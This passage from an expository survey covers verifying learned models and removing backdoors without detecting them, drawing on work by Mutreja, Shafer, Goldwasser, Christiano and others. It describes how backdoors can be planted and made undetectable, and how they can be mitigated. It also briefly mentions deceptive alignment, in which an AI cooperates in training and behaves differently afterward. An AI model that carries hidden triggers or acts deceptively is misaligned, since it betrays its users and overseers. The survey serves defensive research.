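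Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol for unions of d intervals that nearly reaches this limit and gives the full guarantee of Opt_H + ε, without the factor of two. The seller divides the range from 0 to 1 into about d/ε cells, each containing a fraction ε/d of the population, and reports how the labels divide within each cell. The buyer runs an identity test on the report and, if it passes, uses it to compute the best union of intervals. Using cells instead of exact values loses little accuracy, because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, and the cells containing them hold at most a fraction 2ε of the population. Testing a report with k entries takes about √k/ε² examples, so with k = d/ε the buyer needs about √d/ε^2.5.

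For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the numbers are:

| | Order of growth | Labeled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without a seller | d/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Verifying with this protocol | √d/ε^2.5 | 31,600 |
| Least that any verifier needs | √d/ε² | 10,000 |
| Honest seller in this protocol | d²/ε⁴ | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The buyer uses about 3% of the data needed to learn the model. The last row, from the journal version by Mutreja and Shafer (2026), shows a serious obstacle to the business they have in mind, in which a company sells data collection and training along with a proof of quality. The buyer's quick test can reject a report that is slightly wrong by accident, so in this example the honest seller's report has to be about 300 times more accurate than ε. That takes a million times as much data as learning the model. A better protocol might reduce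 the amount of data the seller needs. The buyer's saving also depends on the class being complex. Ignoring constants, the saving disappears once d falls below 1/ε.

### Matching an algorithm instead of a class

People often use training methods that work well enough in practice but have no proven relation to the best model in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a second kind of verification, which uses the expected loss of a particular algorithm as the benchmark. The buyer gets a result at most ε worse than they could expect from running that algorithm themselves.

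One example is choosing a small set of points that touches every link in a network. A simple greedy method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary, and on some networks it finds the smallest possible set. The verified answer comes close to what the greedy method would achieve on the actual network. If there are n points with only a few links each, the buyer needs to see on the order of √n random links. Without help, the buyer would need on the order of n links even to guarantee an answer within twice the minimum.

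Their general protocol covers algorithms that use data only through *statistical queries*, which ask for averages such as the fraction of patients over 60 who are ill. The buyer runs the algorithm, sends each batch of queries to the seller, and checks the answers with an identity test. The amount of data the test needs depends on how finely a batch divides the population. If all the queries concern ten age bands, ten numbers are enough to answer them all, and the test needs little data. Thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions can divide the population into about a billion groups, in which case the buyer would do better to estimate the thirty averages directly.

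### Checking a strategy in a game

Christ, Reichman and Shafer (2025) extended verification from models to strategies in *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games*. In the simplest version, called a bandit problem, a player has n possible actions with unknown payoffs and can learn about an action only by trying it. An untrusted adviser recommends a strategy, which gives each action a probability. The player wants to know whether the strategy is within ε of the best without trying all n actions.

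In general this is impossible, since a single untried action may be much better than the rest. The paper therefore considers only *σ-smooth* strategies, which give no action a probability above σ. With a million actions and σ = 1/1,000, a smooth strategy must use at least 1,000 different actions. If a much better smooth strategy exists, its advantage must come from many actions, and the player may find some of them by trying actions at random.

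In a game with several players, the adviser recommends a smooth strategy to each player and claims that these strategies form an approximate equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain more than ε by switching to another smooth strategy. In his talk on the paper, Shafer (2025) says that checking this claim for k players takes about knσ/ε² payoff queries, up to logarithmic factors. For two players with a million actions each, σ = 1/1,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 200,000 queries. Without an adviser, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to n, and exponentially with the number of players. The restriction to smooth strategies matters in practice because, in a game with a single winning move, a player's recommended strategy could pass this check and still miss that move.

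### Later work by others

In his March 2026 lecture, Shafer listed several extensions by other researchers. In 2024 Tom Gur and colleagues improved the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, and Matthias Caro and colleagues showed how someone with an ordinary computer can check what a quantum computer has learned.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies PAC verification to estimates of how much a model's behavior depends on particular training examples. A verifier working alone would need on the order of 1/ε³ demanding computations to check such an estimate. In the interactive protocol, the prover does most of the computations and the verifier repeats a small random selection. This reduces the number the verifier must do to about 1/ε², or from 1,000 to 100 when ε = 0.1. A few false answers from the prover might go undetected, so the proof also has to show that a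 few errors cannot change the estimate much.

Most of these protocols use identity tests, and Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) help explain why in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*. They study a weaker kind of test, which has to detect a difference between two distributions only if some rule in a fixed class can tell them apart. They prove that any such test yields a protocol in which the verifier needs little data, and that a converse holds under extra conditions. Their protocol for unions of rectangles in several dimensions extends Mutreja and Shafer's work on intervals to models that use more than one measurement. They also prove a lower bound for a modified form of verification, which depends on the particular distribution of inputs.

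A practical problem with all interactive protocols is that the seller has to answer each buyer's questions afresh. In *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, Ngo and Kim (2026) avoid this by having the seller run a statistical-query algorithm once and publish the model with the answers to all k queries. Any user can then replay the algorithm with those answers and check them against their own data. For a given accuracy, finding the answers takes about √k examples, because each query may depend on earlier answers and reusing the same data then risks overfitting. The published queries are fixed, so a user can check all the answers with about log k examples. For a million queries, √k is 1,000 and log k is about 14. Mutreja and Shafer independently made a similar observation in the journal version of their paper.

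The certificate also partly solves the problem of choosing D, because each user checks the model on their own population, and the seller's data can come from a different one. If the two populations differ too much, the user will probably reject the certificate and be left without a model.

These certificates save data but not computing time, because the buyer has to replay the whole algorithm. For a large neural network, that could take about as long as training it. Ngo and Kim also prove that, for a broad family of statistical-query protocols, the number of queries needed to verify a class of VC dimension d grows exponentially with √d. Mutreja and Shafer note that the buyer could hand most of the computation back to the seller and check it with older methods for proving that a program ran correctly. The buyer would then need both kinds of proof.

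## Removing backdoors without detecting them

A model can pass PAC verification and still contain a backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that pays an outside company for a model to screen filings. A human auditor examines the filings the model flags, and the rest go through. The model is 90% accurate on randomly chosen filings, but it passes every filing from a secret list of favored people. It might instead pass any fraudulent filing that spells the address in a certain way, such as "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". Only the company can work out the right spelling for each filing, so it can sell the spellings to tax evaders.

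In 2022 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two co-authors proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can detect certain backdoors. The 2024 paper, which Shafer wrote with Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and Vafa, therefore proposes removing backdoors without looking for them. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper appeared in 2025 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

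### Correcting a program without finding its errors

The method goes back to work from the 1980s on **random self-reducibility**. A problem is random self-reducible if one can compute its answer on any input from its answers on random inputs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (results wrap around after n − 1), but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. If x + y is one of the bad inputs, running the program on it again won't help. Instead, the user can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each of the three calls fails with probability 15%, so all three are correct at least 55% of the time. That is lower than 85%, but it holds for every x and y, and the user can repeat the process with a new u. If n is large, a majority vote over 1,001 repetitions is wrong less than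 once in a thousand times.

The errors in this example are scattered at random, but an attacker could place them deliberately, for instance by making the program fail on every sum that begins with one particular x. Those are a tiny fraction of all sums, but the first call would then always fail. To defend against a backdoor, the defender has to make each query look like an ordinary random input. The attacker then can't spoil many queries without ruining the model's average accuracy, which the defender can measure.

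### What secure mitigation guarantees

Many models have low loss on the same population. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure by which an attacker picks one of these models for its behavior on particular inputs. The definition is deliberately broad and includes attacks nobody has invented yet.

The defender tries to make the attacker's choice irrelevant. For each population, the defender settles on a distribution of clean models, such as the models an honest training run would produce. A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the supplied model and draw labeled examples from the population. It is secure if, for every supplied model with loss at most ε₀, two conditions hold:

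- Security: the mitigator's output is nearly the same as a draw from the clean distribution.
- Accuracy: the output has loss at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

In the strictest version, "nearly the same" means that no test can distinguish the two distributions with more than a negligible advantage. A looser version, for numerical predictions, requires only that the mitigator's prediction on each input almost always falls within δ of the clean model's.

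The reason to trust the output is the same as in differential privacy. If any other accurate model would have led to essentially the same output, the attacker's choice of model had essentially no effect. The output may still be wrong on some inputs. An honestly trained model also makes mistakes, and a tax evader might find one by trial and error, but the company that sold the model has no advantage in finding them.

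The guarantee requires the supplied model to have low loss, which the defender can check on a sample. It also requires the population to belong to a family that the mitigator can handle, which the defender generally has to assume. A mitigator is useful only if it uses much less data or computation than training a new model. A *global* mitigator outputs a whole clean model, while a *local* mitigator returns only the clean prediction for one input, which can take far fewer resources.

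### Recovering a whole clean model

The global mitigator works on functions of n bits, written as weighted sums of parities, as in the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol. It assumes that all inputs are equally likely and that the true labels are close to some function h whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ.

If τ = 0.3, the theorem requires both h and the supplied model to have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)², or 0.0025. No parity's weight can then differ by more than 0.1 between them. Every parity that h uses has a weight of at least 0.2 in the supplied model, and every parity that h doesn't use has a weight of at most 0.1. The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the supplied model to list the parities with large weights, and gets the same list whatever the attacker did. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weights of the listed parities from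 fresh labeled examples.

Mitigation can be much faster than learning. Suppose the label depends on only about log n of the n input bits. A standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes on the order of n^(log n) steps. For n = 1,000, log n is about 10, so that is about 10³⁰ steps. The mitigator's running time grows only polynomially with n.

The method requires the supplied model to be very accurate. For yes-or-no labels, it may mislabel at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs. In the example with 1,000 bits, τ can be as small as 0.002, which allows one error in 36 million inputs. Even in the easiest case, where the label is a single parity and τ = 1, the limit is about 0.7%. The tax authority's model, with its 10% error rate, is too inaccurate for any τ. The constants could probably be improved, but Goldwasser and colleagues also give an example in which their technique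 fails once the squared error reaches τ².

### Cleaning one prediction at a time

The local mitigators deal with numerical labels. In the basic version, inputs are spread evenly over a convex region (one without dents or holes) in n dimensions, and the label is close to a linear function of the input. To get a clean prediction at an input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, the defender does the following:

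1. Pick a random point x in the region and draw the line from x* through x to the edge.
2. Pick a second point x′ on this line in such a way that x′, considered on its own, is also a uniformly random point of the region.
3. Query the model at x and x′, put a straight line through the two predictions, and extend it to x*. Discard the pair if the points are too close together.
4. Repeat many times and take the median of the estimates.

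Each query is a random input, so an attacker who has corrupted 1% of inputs spoils only a few of the estimates, and taking the median discards them.

The second step chooses x′ along the line with a density proportional to rⁿ⁻¹ at distance r from x*, so x′ is nearly always close to the edge of the region. A uniform choice along the line would leave the method open to attack. If the region is a 100-dimensional ball centered at x*, a uniformly chosen point falls within half the radius of x* half the time. That inner half contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ball's volume, so an attacker could corrupt all of it without measurably reducing accuracy.

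As a result, x and x′ are usually close to each other and far from x*. In 100 dimensions, extending the line is like drawing it through two dots a centimeter apart and following it for a meter. Small errors in the model's predictions grow roughly in proportion to n. To guarantee a result within δ at x*, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. For n = 100 and δ = 1, that tolerance is 0.0005.

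In return, the defender needs no labeled examples, and the number of queries does not depend on n. With 3,200 pairs of points, the procedure fails less than once in 5,000 runs. For linear labels this may not save much, since fitting a new linear model takes only on the order of n labeled examples.

The attacker can also still steer the prediction anywhere within the margin of δ. A second version of the mitigator removes this bias on average by comparing the model with fresh labeled examples, if the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. It also reduces the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9. The theorem holds only for "large enough" n, which by the paper's formula means n above roughly 10⁵¹, so the result describes growth rates and is unusable in practice with these constants.

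If the label is a polynomial of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. Learning such a polynomial from scratch takes more labeled examples (with 100 variables and degree 2 it has 5,151 coefficients), so avoiding them is more useful here. But the model must then be very accurate. For a result within 1 of the true label, it must be within about a quarter of a billionth of the true label on at least 97.5% of inputs.

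Some loss of this kind is unavoidable if the answer has to match the true polynomial. For example, the true labels on the 100-dimensional unit ball might be 0 everywhere, or they might be 1 minus the squared distance from the center. These two labelings differ by 1 at the center, but by more than 0.1 on only about 0.5% of inputs. A model that always predicts 0 is therefore accurate to within 0.1 on about 99.5% of inputs under either labeling, and no number of queries to it will reveal which value at the center is right.

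### Where the guarantee stops

Goldwasser and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no mitigator can be more efficient than learning for every population. Unlike an ordinary learner, a mitigator can query a mostly accurate model. But if an algorithm has to work on every population, a learner can draw a moderately large sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer the algorithm's queries from it, so the queries add almost nothing. This argument fails when the inputs are known to be uniform, because a small sample does not resemble a uniform population. The positive results therefore all fix the distribution of inputs.

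That assumption seems to be the main obstacle to using the method. Tax filings and photographs are not spread evenly over a convex region, and their labels are rarely close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. The paper has no experiments on real models, and its authors call their evidence "preliminary".

### Two other ways to defend a prediction

Randomized smoothing also wraps a model in a procedure that queries it several times. It combines the model's predictions at many points close to x*. This works against adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that fool an honestly trained model, because the model still labels most nearby points correctly. But someone who controls the whole model can corrupt its predictions throughout the neighborhood while barely lowering its average accuracy. The local mitigators avoid this by querying points across the whole population.

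The closest theoretical work came out at about the same time from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a population and a clean model, and an input, the trigger, is then chosen at random. The attacker changes the model's label on the trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

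| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the population | Nature | The attacker |
| Who picks the input | The attacker | Chance |
| What the defender can use | The model's answers and sometimes fresh labeled examples | The model's full description, but no true labels |
| True labels | May be noisy | Match a model in the class exactly |
| The defender's task | Give a prediction close to a clean model's | Say whether the input triggers a backdoor |

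In each paper, the attacker controls only one of the two choices. If the attacker in the game could also choose the trigger, the clean and altered models could be mirror images of each other, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of failing in the game is proportional to dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The defender trains new models on samples labeled by the suspect model, each small enough that most contain no altered input, and lets the new models vote on the label of the given input. Any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense exists for general programs of moderate size, because an attacker can scramble the program to hide the change.

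They also found a defense that involves no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and ends at a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. If a backdoor affects very few inputs, those inputs must reach a deep leaf in either the original tree or the altered one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original, so it probably reaches one in the altered tree, and the defender can reject inputs that go unusually deep there.

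Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves cooperatively in training and differently afterward. They note that the analogy is flawed because nothing forces such a system to use a randomly chosen trigger. They also doubt defenses that retrain a model, since similar training produced the problem. Secure mitigation, as Shafer and his co-authors define it, does not require a random trigger or assume anything about why an accurate model misbehaves on some inputs. In principle it would also work for a deceptive model, but only on tasks simple enough for a known mitigator.

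### Detection and mitigation since 2025

Practical detectors still struggle outside the settings they were designed for. *TimeGuard* (2026) reports that three methods for spotting trigger inputs scored between 0.36 and 0.56 on a time-series forecasting dataset, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a good detector may not be enough. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) points out that a self-driving car cannot discard a suspicious input and wait for another, so the defense has to correct the prediction.

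Engineers have built defenses that do this without access to the model's internals. *BDFirewall* (2025) describes a method that tries to strip triggers from inputs, starting with the most visible ones, and reports that it lowered attackers' success rate by an average of 33.25% compared with earlier defenses. Unlike Shafer's theorems, the method applies to realistic models, but it was tested against known attacks, and a new attack might do better. Cleaning the model itself can also fail, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), because a compromised build system can silently restore the backdoor.

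*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) is more encouraging about finding backdoors, at least for those that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker's model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models followed it with 86–94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

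The theorem does not apply to backdoors written directly into a model's weights, and the defender needs labeled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An investigation after an attack may provide such examples, but they can be hard to find beforehand. Kaneko calls oblivious defense "the natural response" when examples are hard to find, so the two approaches complement each other.

The MIT reading group discussed a method for combining several models that also doesn't require inspecting them. It abstains when the models disagree too much about how probable an answer is, and it offers no protection if all of them are unsafe.

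Local mitigation acts after the input arrives, and there is now some theory on why that helps. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study adversarial inputs to honestly trained models. They construct a task in which each question has many valid answers. On this task, a defender who trains on about K examples and publishes a fixed model loses to attackers with only about √K examples, up to logarithmic factors. If the defender can draw about √K more examples after seeing the questions, they can withstand attackers with about K examples, either by answering correctly or by noticing that the questions are unusual. For K = 1,000,000, this takes on the order of 1,000 extra examples. The proof relies on several heavy cryptographic tools, and the researchers designed the task to prove this result, so it is not yet known whether any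 natural task behaves this way.
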